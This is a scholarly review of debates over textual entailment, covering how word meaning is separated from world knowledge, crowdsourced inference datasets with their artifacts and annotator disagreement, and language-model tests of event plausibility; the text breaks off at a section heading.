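Some inferences are hard to place even among these three. Karttunen (2007), in *Word Play*, contrasts "manage to", which entails that the thing happened, with "be able to". A reader of "The president was able to attend the meeting" may conclude that the president attended, if nothing suggests otherwise, but the writer can add "but decided not to" without contradiction. Karttunen was more puzzled by phrases such as "didn't hesitate to". Writers who use it nearly always mean that the person did the thing, yet the idea of hesitating doesn't explain why. Karttunen wondered whether such inferences rest on entailment or on a convention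 of usage. Either way, readers draw them by knowing how English speakers use the phrase.

Zaenen and colleagues thought that these three kinds covered everything an author commits herself to through the words alone, but that a test could not stop there. They couldn't say whether knowing that Tuesday follows Monday, or that some years are leap years, is knowledge of English or of the world, but they held that any test of inference needs such facts. They said the same of the geometry of ordinary space, which tells us where something is after it has moved. Readers share calendars, measurements and geometry so completely that separating them from language would be impossible. Widely known facts that don't change, such as that Baghdad is in Iraq, are easier to separate, but Zaenen and colleagues saw no point in excluding them. They asked only for a more explicit account of which facts count.

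### BSE and "Teen Spirit"

Their best evidence that the organisers had no such account is a pair of examples from the development set. In one, the premise mentions cows with BSE, "the so-called mad cow disease". The hypothesis is that bovine spongiform encephalopathy is another name for mad cow disease, and the official answer was "true". Readers must know what "BSE" stands for here, since it can also stand for Bombay Stock Exchange or breast self-examination. In the other, the premise links a remark by Nirvana's leader Kurt Cobain to "his 'Teen Spirit' coda". The hypothesis is that "Smells Like Teen Spirit" is a song by Nirvana, and the official answer was "false". Zaenen and colleagues asked why a reader may expand "BSE" but not "Teen Spirit".

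The rule from the 2007 tutorial provides a partial but weak defence. A reader who expands "BSE" has only the full name, and the premise adds that BSE is mad cow disease. A reader who expands "Teen Spirit" must already know that it is short for the title of a Nirvana song, which is almost the whole hypothesis, so the premise adds nothing. But the rule depends on separating facts that readers learn together. Anyone who knows what BSE stands for almost certainly knows that it is mad cow disease, and then the premise adds nothing there either.

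Zaenen and colleagues listed other answers that they thought wrong:

- "Green cards are becoming more difficult to obtain" supposedly entailed that a green card is now difficult to receive, though something can become harder and still be easy.
- Hippos that come into conflict with people quite often supposedly attack them, though "attack" is the more specific word.
- A claim by al Qaida to have kidnapped an American supposedly showed that somebody had, although a reader who trusts the journalist need not trust al Qaida.
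- Women were suing Wal-Mart because, they said, it had kept them out of management jobs for being women. The official answer was that this entails a suit for sexual discrimination, which Zaenen and colleagues thought took specialized legal knowledge.

The first three complaints concern what words mean and whom to believe, and the first and third are right. The second, about hippos, is less clear, since it is hard to imagine what else a conflict with a hippo would be. The complaint about Wal-Mart is weaker, because most people would say that refusing someone a job for being a woman is discrimination by definition. The three specialists in meaning who made the complaint treat this as a fact about the law, but many speakers would treat it as part of the word's meaning.

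Some errors came from how the organisers had collected the data. They often paired sentences from different reports of one event. For example, one writer might say that the White House "failed to act" on a threat and another that it "ignored" it. Neither sentence entails the other, although both entail that the White House did not act. Zaenen and colleagues proposed adding invented pairs that cover the kinds of inference they had described. They answered the objection that invented sentences are artificial by saying that separating linguistic from world knowledge is "in any case artificial", but that nobody could solve the whole problem without first dividing it into parts. Hobbs gives nearly the same defence for dividing his seven statements.

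### Manning's reply and the rejoinder

Christopher Manning, whose Stanford group had entered the first challenge, replied in 2006. His reply has the same main title as the paper it answers, and continues "It's hard to circumscribe, but you know it when you see it". He lists it as a manuscript in *Papers and publications*. He argued that the judgments of ordinary readers should define the task, whatever knowledge they use.

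The reasons are mainly practical. Suppose a customer writes to a company that a Squeezebox, a music player, regularly skips during playback. The company would like its software to conclude that the customer has set up the device and can hear music through it. A program that reads that Jorma Ollila joined Nokia in 1985 and held several management posts "before taking the helm" in 1992 should record that he has been its chief executive. People can argue about whether "taking the helm" means becoming chief executive or only suggests it to readers who know about companies, but the distinction doesn't matter to someone who needs the answer.

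*Robust Textual Inference* (Manning 2006), an abstract for a talk that April, described the aim as drawing conclusions "as a human would", using whatever common-sense knowledge this requires. Its example requires little such knowledge. From a report that Romano Prodi met George Bush to discuss abolishing farming subsidies in Europe and the US, a program should conclude that Bush has met Prodi and that the US has farming subsidies, but not that Bush abolished subsidies in Europe. The 2005 classification covers all of this. The meeting is an entailment, the existence of the subsidies is a presupposition, and the mistaken conclusion comes from confusing discussing something with doing it.

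Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen replied in *Circumscribing is not excluding* (2006) that marking off the inferences that come from language does not mean dropping the others from the test. This fits what they had said about Baghdad and Iraq, but it fits the Wal-Mart example less well, because they had wanted that one excluded. It does match the PARC group's practice elsewhere. For a pilot evaluation in AQUAINT, a US government research programme on question answering, Crouch and other annotators marked whether each inference was strict or merely plausible, and whether it came from language or from world knowledge. An annotator could therefore accept "Maria can drive" and label it as plausible and based on world knowledge.

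The two sides were answering different questions, and each has the stronger case on its own. Manning is right about which answers should count as correct. If readers agree that the suit against Wal-Mart is about discrimination, a program that rejects the inference because it takes legal knowledge is no use to anyone. The PARC group is right that marking answers correct or incorrect doesn't teach researchers enough. A score of 59% doesn't show whether the program failed on the other 41% of pairs because it lacked facts or because it misread "didn't". To find out, somebody has to label the pairs by what they require. But if the labels include the source of the knowledge, an annotator who must choose between "linguistic" and "world" for the Wal-Mart pair faces the same difficulty Zaenen and colleagues did.

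### Whose background knowledge?

Ordinary readers also differ in what they know, a problem Korman and colleagues addressed in 2018. "There are Algerians in Paris" should entail "There are Algerians in France", because people typically know where Paris is. Most people have never heard of Tauranga, but someone searching the archive of the *New Zealand Herald* would want "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" to entail "Phil Rudd is from New Zealand". Likewise, chemists know that ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is FeSO4·7H2O, so a search engine for chemists should treat the names as equivalent, though a reader who doesn't know chemistry would learn nothing from the match. Korman and colleagues concluded that entailment between texts is relative to a group of readers, and that a system's designers should give it the background facts known to the group it serves.

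Korman and colleagues also argued that "would infer" makes the definition of textual entailment too narrow. "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" shows that Charles doesn't have ablutophobia, the fear of bathing, but hardly anyone who reads the sentence would think of it. "Most probably true" makes the definition too broad. A reader told that John entered a raffle with a million tickets can infer that he most probably lost, but the sentence doesn't entail that he lost. Korman and colleagues therefore proposed instead that one text entails another for a group if members of that group, on reading the first, would typically be *justified* in inferring the second.

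This definition improves on Manning's proposal while keeping its spirit. It explains the puzzle about "BSE" and "Teen Spirit" by the choice of audience, since the answers could be consistent for readers who follow farming news but not the charts. But annotators can report what they would infer more easily than what they would be justified in inferring, and the dispute shifts to which inferences are justified. The definition also doesn't restore a line between word meaning and world knowledge, because it makes no difference whether readers know Tauranga from a dictionary or an atlas.

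### Counting the knowledge

Other researchers studied what knowledge the pairs require rather than how to define entailment. In *On the Role of Lexical and World Knowledge in RTE3*, Clark, Harrison and colleagues (2007) examined a sample of pairs with the answer "yes" from the third challenge to see what knowledge would justify each answer and which existing databases could supply it. Peter Clark did the same pair by pair for the fifth challenge in *What Knowledge is Needed to Solve the RTE5 Textual Entailment Challenge* (2018). In one of those pairs, the reader must infer "a river overflows its banks" from "a river floods".

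Clark used WordNet's definitions as the main source of knowledge, assuming that someone had completely translated them into logic, though nobody had. A definition of "flood" as water overflowing onto dry land gives a program most of the knowledge it needs, but the program also needs to know that rivers have banks where the dry land begins. People learn this from both language and experience of rivers, probably at the same time, and Clark's method doesn't require anyone to separate the two sources.

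In 2010 Mark Sammons, V. G. Vinod Vydiswaran and Dan Roth called for researchers to label each inference pair with the phenomena and knowledge it involves, because a system's accuracy doesn't show what it lacks. LoBue and Yates (2011), in *Types of Common-Sense Knowledge Needed for Recognizing Textual Entailment*, adapted this method to concentrate on world knowledge. They started with the 600 pairs of the fifth challenge and dropped those with the answer "unknown", as well as those that one could decide mostly with grammar, synonyms, more general words or the reference of pronouns, which left 108 pairs.

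For each of the 108, one of the two wrote out the steps from premise to answer, which took more than three months. In one pair, the premise reports that Nadya Suleman gave birth to octuplets in January and now has four of them at home, along with her six other children. The hypothesis is that she has 14 children. The proof, in condensed form, has two steps:

1. Octuplets are eight children (a definition).
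2. 8 + 6 = 14 (arithmetic).

Neither step is what people usually mean by common sense. The first is word meaning by almost anyone's standard, and the second belongs with the calendars and measurements that Zaenen and colleagues thought inseparable from language. The proof also relies on unstated steps. It follows from the meaning of the English word "other" that the six are not among the eight. The reader also makes an assumption about this family, that all eight babies are still alive, because the report would surely have mentioned a death.

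The proofs contained 221 statements of knowledge, which LoBue and Yates sorted into 20 categories. Five undergraduates, all native speakers of English with no background in language processing, then assigned each statement to a category. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.678 overall. It varied greatly between categories:

| Category | Example | Kappa | Nearest kind in the 2005 classification |
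|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 115 passengers and 6 crew make 121 people | 0.968 | Shared measurement |
| Geography | Sydney is in Australia | 0.927 | Widely known, unchanging fact |
| Omniscience | If a report lists someone's charges, there are no others | 0.828 | Conversational implicature |
| Definition | A seat holds one person | 0.633 | Entailment |
| Argument types | Whatever adopts children is a person | 0.180 | Entailment, if selectional restrictions are part of meaning |
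| Prominent relationship | "Da Vinci's Mona Lisa" is the one da Vinci painted | 0.145 | None |

LoBue and Yates didn't think the low agreement figures showed that the categories were bad. Some statements fitted one category by subject and another by logical form, and the instructions may not have made clear which took priority. The proofs also used similar sentences for different kinds of rule. "Painters paint paintings" stood for a rule about an unstated relation: if a painting is somehow a painter's, then the painter painted it. "People adopt children" stood for a rule about who can adopt. The students read both quickly as plain remarks about people. Merging these two categories raised kappa only to 0.250, and LoBue and Yates expected better training to do more. Merging two others, one for relations that allow a single value (a person has one father) and one for things that exclude each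 other, raised kappa to 0.784, so they thought their division between those two might be at fault.

This explanation is plausible. Anyone can see that a statement is about a place or a number, but recognizing a restriction on what a verb combines with takes a theory of verbs. Katz and Fodor built their dictionary on such restrictions, and experimenters use them to construct "misuse of words" sentences. Five literate speakers couldn't reliably pick them out from a list of facts about the world, though the figure is rough because there were only about seven cases.

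The kappas don't measure agreement about where the border lies. LoBue and Yates drew it beforehand, when they chose the 108 pairs, and based it largely on what WordNet already contained. They also excluded cases that depended on working out what pronouns refer to, though they admit they couldn't cleanly separate world knowledge from linguistic cues there. So 108 out of 600 is not the share of inferences that need world knowledge. Definitions and argument types, which a traditional lexicographer would count as word meaning, make up about 11% of the 221 statements on the "world" side, and the rule about unlisted charges is a Gricean assumption about authors. The most familiar categories, such as geography, parts and causes, covered only about 40% of the statements. Four statements fitted no recognizable category, including one that motorcycle manufacturers often sponsor teams in motorcycle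 sports.

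## Crowd labels and disagreement about what follows

Each Recognising Textual Entailment challenge supplied fewer than a thousand pairs, too few to train a neural network. To get hundreds of thousands, researchers paid people online to write the hypotheses. The researchers didn't instruct these workers to separate their knowledge of English from their knowledge of the world.

### Captions and what workers know about the world

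Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, which has 570,152 pairs. Manning was one of the four authors, and the corpus follows the position he had defended in 2006, that ordinary readers' judgments should define the task. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, saw the caption of a photo but not the photo. "Using only the caption and what you know about the world", they had to write three new captions. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave these examples:

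- "There are animals outdoors" is definitely true of the photo (entailment).
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true (neutral).
- "The pets are sitting on a couch" is definitely false (contradiction).

This wording lets workers use anything they know about the world. It is stricter than the PASCAL definition only in requiring an entailment to be definitely true rather than most likely true. Workers therefore had to decide for themselves when world knowledge made a statement definitely true. If "Maria managed to park her van outside the bakery" had been a caption, one worker could have offered "Maria can drive" as definitely true, while another, thinking that the van could have rolled down a slope, could have offered it as something that might be true. Even the sample contradiction requires an assumption, because it is false of the photo only if the pets are the two dogs.

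The photos did solve the separate problem of deciding whether two sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both are about the same boat. If annotators always assumed a single event, a sentence about a judge's appointment to the Supreme Court would contradict one about somebody's lunch. It is usually clear that two captions for one photo describe the same scene.

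*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes MultiNLI, which was collected by nearly the same method. Its 433,000 pairs start from ten genres of English, including telephone calls, travel guides and fiction. The prompt for most non-fiction again told workers to use "what you know about the world" and asked for sentences that were definitely correct, possibly correct and definitely incorrect. Williams and colleagues present the task as a test of whether a program can represent the meanings of words and their combinations. They also note that the hypotheses can rely heavily on world knowledge, so a program could fail because it lacks facts.

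Four more workers labeled each pair in a sample from each corpus, and the majority of the five labels became the official one. At least three workers agreed on 98% of the pairs, but all five agreed on only 58%. In SNLI, kappa was 0.70 overall and lowest, at 0.60, for "neutral", the label that depends most on how strictly a worker takes "definitely". The 387 workers behind MultiNLI came through a company, and Williams and colleagues received no demographic information about them, so it is unknown whose knowledge of the world the labels represent.

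### Two test sets that kept a line

In *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models* (2014), Marco Marelli and colleagues described SICK, a set of about 10,000 sentence pairs for testing whether programs can combine word meanings. To keep the test on that ability, they avoided names, idioms and telegraphic language. The pairs require general knowledge about concepts, such as that a bride and a groom form a couple, but not encyclopedic knowledge about particular people and places.

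On Hobbs's list of seven statements, this boundary falls between the sixth, that people use barges to carry goods, and the seventh, which is about one barge and one airliner. Katz and Fodor would have put the boundary much earlier, since they excluded even the fact that horses wear shoes. But a boundary between kinds of things and individuals is easy to apply, because removing names removes most facts about individuals.

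*GLUE* (2018), a collection of tests for language-understanding programs, includes a small diagnostic set of 1,100 examples. Its designers edited sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers into pairs and labelled each pair in both directions. They tagged every example with the phenomena it illustrates, including world knowledge. This is close to what the PARC group meant by marking off some inferences without excluding the rest.

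| Group of tags | Examples | An inference in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical semantics | 368 | "SNL" is "Saturday Night Live" |
| Predicate-argument structure | 424 | If Jake broke the vase, the vase broke |
| Logic | 364 | If I have no pet squirrels, I have no happy pet squirrels |
| Knowledge | 284 | If there are amazing hikes around Mt. Fuji, there are amazing hikes in Japan |

The counts add up to more than 1,100 because an example can have several tags. The designers concede that readers need world knowledge for every kind of example, at least to choose the right senses of words. They use the knowledge tag only for pairs that require more than this, and say the categories are open to debate.

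Some of the tags that separate lexical meaning from world knowledge are debatable. Expanding "SNL" counts as lexical, although Zaenen and colleagues could see no principle that let readers expand "BSE" but not "Teen Spirit". The inference that a strongly exothermic reaction gets hot counts as knowledge, although many people would say that "exothermic" means giving off heat. Six researchers who labelled 100 of the examples agreed well about which inferences hold (a kappa of 0.73), but that figure doesn't cover the tags. The designers also advise against comparing one program's scores across groups, so scoring lower on knowledge than on logic would not establish that a program lacks facts.

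### Guessing the label without the premise

People who have to write three sentences for every premise fall into habits. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses and their labels, without the premises. It got 67.0% on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label would give 34%. On MultiNLI, where that strategy would give 35%, it got 53.9% for the genres in its training data and 52.3% for the others. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reported that a similar program did significantly better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets.

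The clues come from workers' shortcuts. To make a caption false, they often used a negative word such as "nobody", or said the people in the photo were asleep, which rules out almost any activity. Cats are common in SNLI's contradictions, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. To make a caption possibly true, workers added an adjective or a purpose, as in a woman selling bamboo sticks "to help provide for her family". To keep it true, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some". Length is also a clue, since 60% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses have seven words or fewer, while half of the neutral ones have nine or more. The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits, because their examples include "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause about a stick.

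The classifier has learned how workers write false captions. It has no premise, so it can't be judging whether a hypothesis follows from one. It also isn't using facts about the world. A model can answer some inference items from memory, because a hypothesis like "Paris is in France" is true whatever the premise, but no general knowledge reveals whether a man in an unseen photo is asleep.

The classifier's 67% weakens the evidence from high scores on SNLI, but it doesn't show that SNLI can be solved without world knowledge or that its labels are wrong. Gururangan and colleagues point out that a pair can contain a clue and still have the right label, and "animal" does follow from "dog". The best of three strong programs of the time got 86.5% on SNLI overall, but 93.4% on the pairs the classifier had got right and 72.7% on the others, which were harder. The program had learned something about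 how premises and hypotheses are related, but less than its overall score suggests.

Removing the easy pairs doesn't solve the problem. If one deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining hypotheses with "no" are all neutral or entailed, so the word becomes a clue against contradiction. Using a language model to write the hypotheses doesn't solve it either, since *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found such clues in model-written pairs. Classifiers trained on one model's pairs did much better on other models' pairs than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' hypotheses share patterns of their own.

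The hypotheses also contain workers' beliefs. Rudinger and colleagues reported in 2017 that SNLI hypotheses include stereotypes about gender, race, religion and age. People told to use their knowledge of the world will also use their false beliefs about it.

### A hundred labels for one pair

Researchers usually keep the majority label and treat dissent as carelessness. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether it is. They collected new ratings for pairs from five datasets, including SNLI, MultiNLI and PASCAL data, on a scale from −50 (clear contradiction) to 50 (clear entailment). The disagreement very often persisted when they added raters and when they changed how much context the raters saw. A mixture of several bell curves also fit the ratings better than a single curve, as one would expect if raters held different views rather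 than scattering around one answer.

Part of the spread in ratings comes from the raters' habits. *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects* (2020) compares how different people used Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's scale on the same 20 pairs, and proposes training models that estimate each annotator's bias separately.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built ChaosNLI by collecting 100 labels for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI and 1,532 items from a related dataset. The best programs of the time were almost always right on pairs where people agreed, and barely better than guessing where people disagreed. Disagreement is overrepresented in ChaosNLI because its MultiNLI pairs are ones on which exactly three of the five original workers had agreed. Some of those disagreements disappeared with more labels.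 One pair that had split the five workers three to two got 97 of 100 votes for entailment.

Other pairs stay divided. Suppose that 100 people judge whether "Maria can drive" follows from the sentence about her van, and that 52 choose entailment, 46 neutral and 2 contradiction. These numbers are invented, but one real pair in ChaosNLI split 45, 52 and 3. Entropy measures how spread out the labels are:

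H = −(0.52 log₂ 0.52 + 0.46 log₂ 0.46 + 0.02 log₂ 0.02) ≈ 0.49 + 0.52 + 0.11 = 1.12 bits

Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees, 1 when people divide evenly between two labels, and about 1.58 when they divide evenly among three. The labels for the pair about Maria are therefore slightly more divided than an even split between two labels.

If a program has to match the next person's answer, its best strategy is to say "entailment" every time, which will be right 52% of the time. The official label is hardly more reliable. If five workers chosen at random from this population label the pair, a majority will choose entailment about 54% of the time and neutral about 43% of the time, and otherwise there will be no majority. A program may therefore be marked wrong on such pairs only because of which five people the researchers happened to ask. This accounts for some of the poor performance that Nie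 and colleagues found on divided pairs.

### Where the disagreement comes from

*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) examines 450 ChaosNLI pairs and lists ten sources of disagreement. Several sources can apply to the same pair.

The most common source of disagreement, with 165 pairs, was an inference that is probable but not certain. In one pair, somebody says "It's absurd but I can't help it", Sir James nods, and the hypothesis is that Sir James thinks it's absurd. Of 100 annotators, 63 chose entailment, 35 neutral and 2 contradiction. Those who chose entailment relied on what a nod usually means. Another 124 pairs depended on the meaning of a particular word, and 75 on whether the two sentences were about the same person or event.

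By this count, people's assumptions about what usually happens play a part in over a third of these pairs, which Nie and colleagues chose because they were disputed. The real share may be higher, because disputes about words can also involve world knowledge. A speaker in MultiNLI complains that a place isn't large enough and that "they squeezed about forty thousand people in there". Three workers thought it followed that the place doesn't hold many people, and two thought the premise contradicted this. All five presumably knew what "many" means, but they may have differed over how many people a stadium ought to hold, or over whether the place was a stadium at all.

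A label doesn't show why somebody chose it, so newer projects also collect annotators' reasons. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), annotators labelled 500 MultiNLI pairs, wrote an explanation for each label (1,933 in all), and then judged whether each explanation supported its label. The study counts a label as genuine variation if its explanation is valid and as an error if it isn't. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which reanalyses the data, reports that there were four annotators, who made these judgments blind two months after the labelling.

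*LiTEx* (2025) sorts such explanations by the kind of reasoning they express. Six of its categories are text-based, including word meaning, grammar, logical conflict and "absence of mention", which is for explanations based on something the premise doesn't mention. The other two are based on world knowledge. One covers everyday facts, such as fire being hot, and the other covers norms and expectations, such as not wearing white to a funeral, which is a norm only in some cultures. An annotator applied the scheme to 1,002 SNLI pairs with three explanations each. The three explanations for a pair always supported the same label, but for 61.2% of the pairs they fell into more than one category.

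Two people sorting a separate sample reached a kappa of 0.862, far higher than LoBue and Yates's students. Their task was easier, because the scheme classifies what an explanation says, not what the inference requires. As a result, two explanations of the same step can fall into different categories. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the categories to VariErr and to LiveNLI, a similar dataset. In one example, the premise says that something is "highly magnified", and the hypothesis is that it is plainly amplified. One annotator explained that magnification is a form of amplification, which Hong and colleagues classify as world knowledge. Another explained that the words mean the same thing, which they classify as word meaning. *LiTEx* also counts the step from "takes off her shoes" to "barefoot" as text-based, though that step assumes that the girl has no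 socks on.

Annotators also differ in how often they give knowledge-based reasons. Hong and colleagues compared people who had labelled the same pairs, and found that such reasons made up 14% to 33% of each person's explanations among the four VariErr annotators, and 20% to 56% among four people in LiveNLI. Annotators often chose the same label for different kinds of reason, but when two gave the same kind of reason for a pair, they usually agreed on the label.

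One pair in both datasets shows several of these differences. The premise says that an author began with hunches about what can go wrong in agency management, and the hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. Three VariErr annotators chose "neutral" because the premise doesn't say whether the hunches were realistic. In LiveNLI, one person chose "contradiction" because somebody who plans to write about a subject probably knows something about it. Another chose "contradiction" only because the premise didn't say that the hunches were unrealistic, which is a reason for choosing "neutral". The first person made a different assumption about the world, while the second seems to have made a mistake, but their labels are the same.

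### Label distributions or stricter guidelines

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, like Nie and colleagues, argue that a program should predict the distribution of people's judgments, not just the majority label. This makes sense for Sir James's nod, because the 63 votes for entailment can be read as a rough estimate of how likely it is that he agrees.

Jiang and de Marneffe show that other distributions can't be read this way. In one pair, the premise says that Jahangir's wife built something for her father, who served as Mughal Prime Minister, and the hypothesis says that Jahangir held that office. Of the 100 labels, 24 were entailment, 45 neutral and 31 contradiction. People who assume that both sentences are about the same Prime Minister see a contradiction, while those who allow for two judge the hypothesis neutral. The split can therefore arise without any one person being 31% sure of a contradiction.

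Guidelines could settle that kind of dispute, much as SNLI's photos did. They could also specify which moment a hypothesis refers to, another source of disagreement on Jiang and de Marneffe's list. Guidelines are sometimes needed even when people agree. The pair that got 97 votes for entailment has a premise about empty hospital beds and a hypothesis that adds "said the report", although the premise mentions no report. Most readers accepted the addition, but a program that learned to do the same would judge summaries poorly because it would accept invented sources.

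A distribution of labels can also give weight to mistakes. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) argues that annotators disagree about sentences like "Sarah began the book" because some of them can't think of another scenario, and that usually only one label is correct. An annotator who doesn't consider that Sarah might have begun writing the book will accept that she began reading it, but that label isn't evidence that she did.

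Stricter guidelines also have drawbacks. Each rule takes the labels further from what ordinary readers would conclude, and a rule about which knowledge counts would need the boundary that the PARC group couldn't draw for the Wal-Mart pair. Collecting a distribution of labels for each pair avoids that decision, but at 100 labels a pair, SNLI would need 57 million labels. A distribution also describes only the people who answered. If Korman and colleagues are right that entailment is relative to a group of readers, a distribution from anonymous workers is little evidence of what chemists or New Zealanders would infer.

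*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues for identifying the ambiguities behind disagreement and sorting them into types, instead of only modelling the spread of labels. This seems better wherever the cause can be found. Annotation rules can deal with reference and time, while probable inferences need a question about probability. For the pair about Maria, annotators could say whether she must be able to drive if the sentence is true, and then how likely it is that she can. The 52 who chose "entailment" and the 46 who chose "neutral" might give nearly the same answers to both questions.

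## What language models learn about words and about the world

Annotators who judge whether Maria can drive could answer one question about what must be true and another about what is likely. A language model's training supplies only probabilities of words, not of events. Developers train the model on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that came next.

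Nothing in the text marks why one word came next and another didn't. After "The Dutch trains are", "white" is a false continuation and "sour" a misuse of words, but the training procedure treats both simply as words that did not occur. Researchers measure how unexpected a word or phrase *c* is after a context *p* by its **surprisal**:

S(c | p) = −log P(c | p)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives "yellow" a probability of 1/32 here, and "white" and "sour" 1/4,096 each. With logarithms to base 2, "yellow" has a surprisal of 5 bits and the other two have 12. The Dutch readers' brain rhythms differed between the two mistakes, but surprisal is a single number, so we can't tell from it why a word is unexpected. A word can also have high surprisal without being a mistake. "Xanthous", a rare synonym of "yellow", would probably have a higher surprisal than "white", although it makes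 the sentence true.

### What a minimal pair holds constant

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, express the probability of a sentence *s* as a sum over the ways in which somebody could have come to write it:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m)

Here *m* is the message the writer wants to express, and *g* is 1 if the writer expresses it grammatically and 0 otherwise. A grammatical sentence with an unusual message can therefore be less probable than an ungrammatical one. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

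Researchers get around this with **minimal pairs**, two sentences that differ only in the feature under study. Suppose that writers make a mistake with a small probability ε, that there are K equally likely mistakes, and that the intended message has probability P(m). If no other message contributes much, the grammatical sentence has a probability of about (1 − ε)P(m), and the version with one mistake about ε(1 − ε)P(m)/K. The ratio of the two is K/ε, which doesn't depend on P(m), so the comparison reflects only grammar. Because messages vary so much in probability, this analysis predicts that no single probability cut-off will separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, although critics had argued that a model with real knowledge of grammar should allow one. Tests on 280,000 English and Chinese pairs supported this prediction.

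The argument justifies using minimal pairs to test grammar, but it doesn't extend to "white" and "sour", because replacing one with the other changes the message. If both sentences are grammatical, their probabilities differ only because of P(m), the probability of the message, and the formula doesn't separate the effect of word meaning on P(m) from the effect of facts.

### Laptops that buy teachers

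Researchers have used minimal pairs to find out what models learn about events. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested five models released between 2018 and 2023 and counted how often each gave the higher score to the more plausible sentence in a pair. People also rated the same sentences.

| Pair | Less plausible version | Models correct | People correct |
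|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop / The laptop bought the teacher | Impossible | 93–98% | 100% |
| The actor won the award / The actor won the battle | Unlikely | 86–93% | 99% |
| The nanny tutored the boy / The boy tutored the nanny | Unlikely | 74–84% | 95% |

Kauf and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between impossible and unlikely events. One is that "buy" has a selectional restriction, meaning that it requires a living buyer, and models can learn such restrictions from text because so many sentences obey them. The other is reporting bias. People seldom write about ordinary events and like to write about odd ones, so text overstates how often unlikely events happen. It rarely describes impossible events, such as a laptop buying a teacher.

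If the first explanation is right, word prediction alone produces something like Katz and Fodor's boundary. But the laptop sentences were also more extreme. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the two halves of a laptop pair 0.78 apart on average, and the two halves of a nanny pair only 0.38 apart. The models may have done better just because the difference was larger, the same weakness that affected the reading experiments with brains and croissants. A third set of pairs counts against this. People rated sentences like "The cop is arresting the criminal" and their reversals 0.76 apart, almost as far as the laptop pairs, yet the models got only 85% of them right. That set has just 38 pairs, though, so the shortfall is only about four pairs.

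Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, asked whether models separate impossible events from unlikely ones or merely recognize typical ones. Their sentences about a medical discovery varied how well the last word fitted the topic:

| "The cure for the disease was discovered by the ..." | Possible? | Related to the topic? |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | Yes, and typical | Yes |
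| guest | Yes, but unusual | No |
| medication | No | Yes |
| stamp | No | No |

The researchers tested 35 models trained only to predict the next word, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2. The models usually gave "doctor" a higher probability than an impossible word. When the choice was between words like "guest" and "medication", every model scored at chance or below, and larger models did no better. In one family of models available at many sizes and stages of training, scores on the other comparisons generally rose with training, but scores on this one never exceeded chance.

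Relatedness doesn't seem to affect human readers in this way. The English sentences are adapted from Paczynski and Kuperberg's reading experiment, in which relatedness reduced the N400 for unlikely agents but not for inanimate ones. The models' probabilities therefore blur a distinction that readers make, at least as measured by the N400.

### Shades of impossibility

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, added a fourth category, inconceivable, for events that nobody can conceive of in any possible world. One of their 70 items describes washing your hair with shampoo (probable), detergent (improbable), a rainbow (impossible) or applause (inconceivable). When 149 people sorted the events, they chose the researchers' category for 96% of the probable events, 55% of the improbable, 63% of the impossible and 83% of the inconceivable. Another 50 people rated how likely each event was,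 from 0 to 100. Impossible events averaged 5.0 and inconceivable ones 4.2, a difference too small to be reliable. People evidently distinguish these two categories by something other than likelihood.

In five models from GPT-2 to Llama 3, the average surprisal of the endings rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable. Word frequency can't explain the last step, because the inconceivable endings were the more common expressions, which should have lowered their surprisal. Simple counts of word sequences can't explain the pattern either, since a program that used such counts from 2.6 trillion tokens did not separate the four categories. One model, studied at successive stages of training, separated the impossible from the inconceivable before it separated the improbable from the impossible.

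This is consistent with the result about the cure. Hu, Sosa and Ullman report averages over endings that weren't chosen to mislead, whereas the word "medication" was. A model's probabilities can follow a distinction on average but not when another influence opposes it.

These categories are unsettled. Using a rainbow as shampoo might be impossible because of physics, or because "wash with" requires a liquid, and Hu, Sosa and Ullman acknowledge that the item fits neither description neatly. Kauf and colleagues and Michaelov and colleagues call a lifeless thing that acts like a person impossible. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, classify the same laptop sentences as "inconceivable" because they violate a selectional restriction. Yet listeners had no trouble conceiving of a peanut in love after hearing a story about one.

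### EWoK

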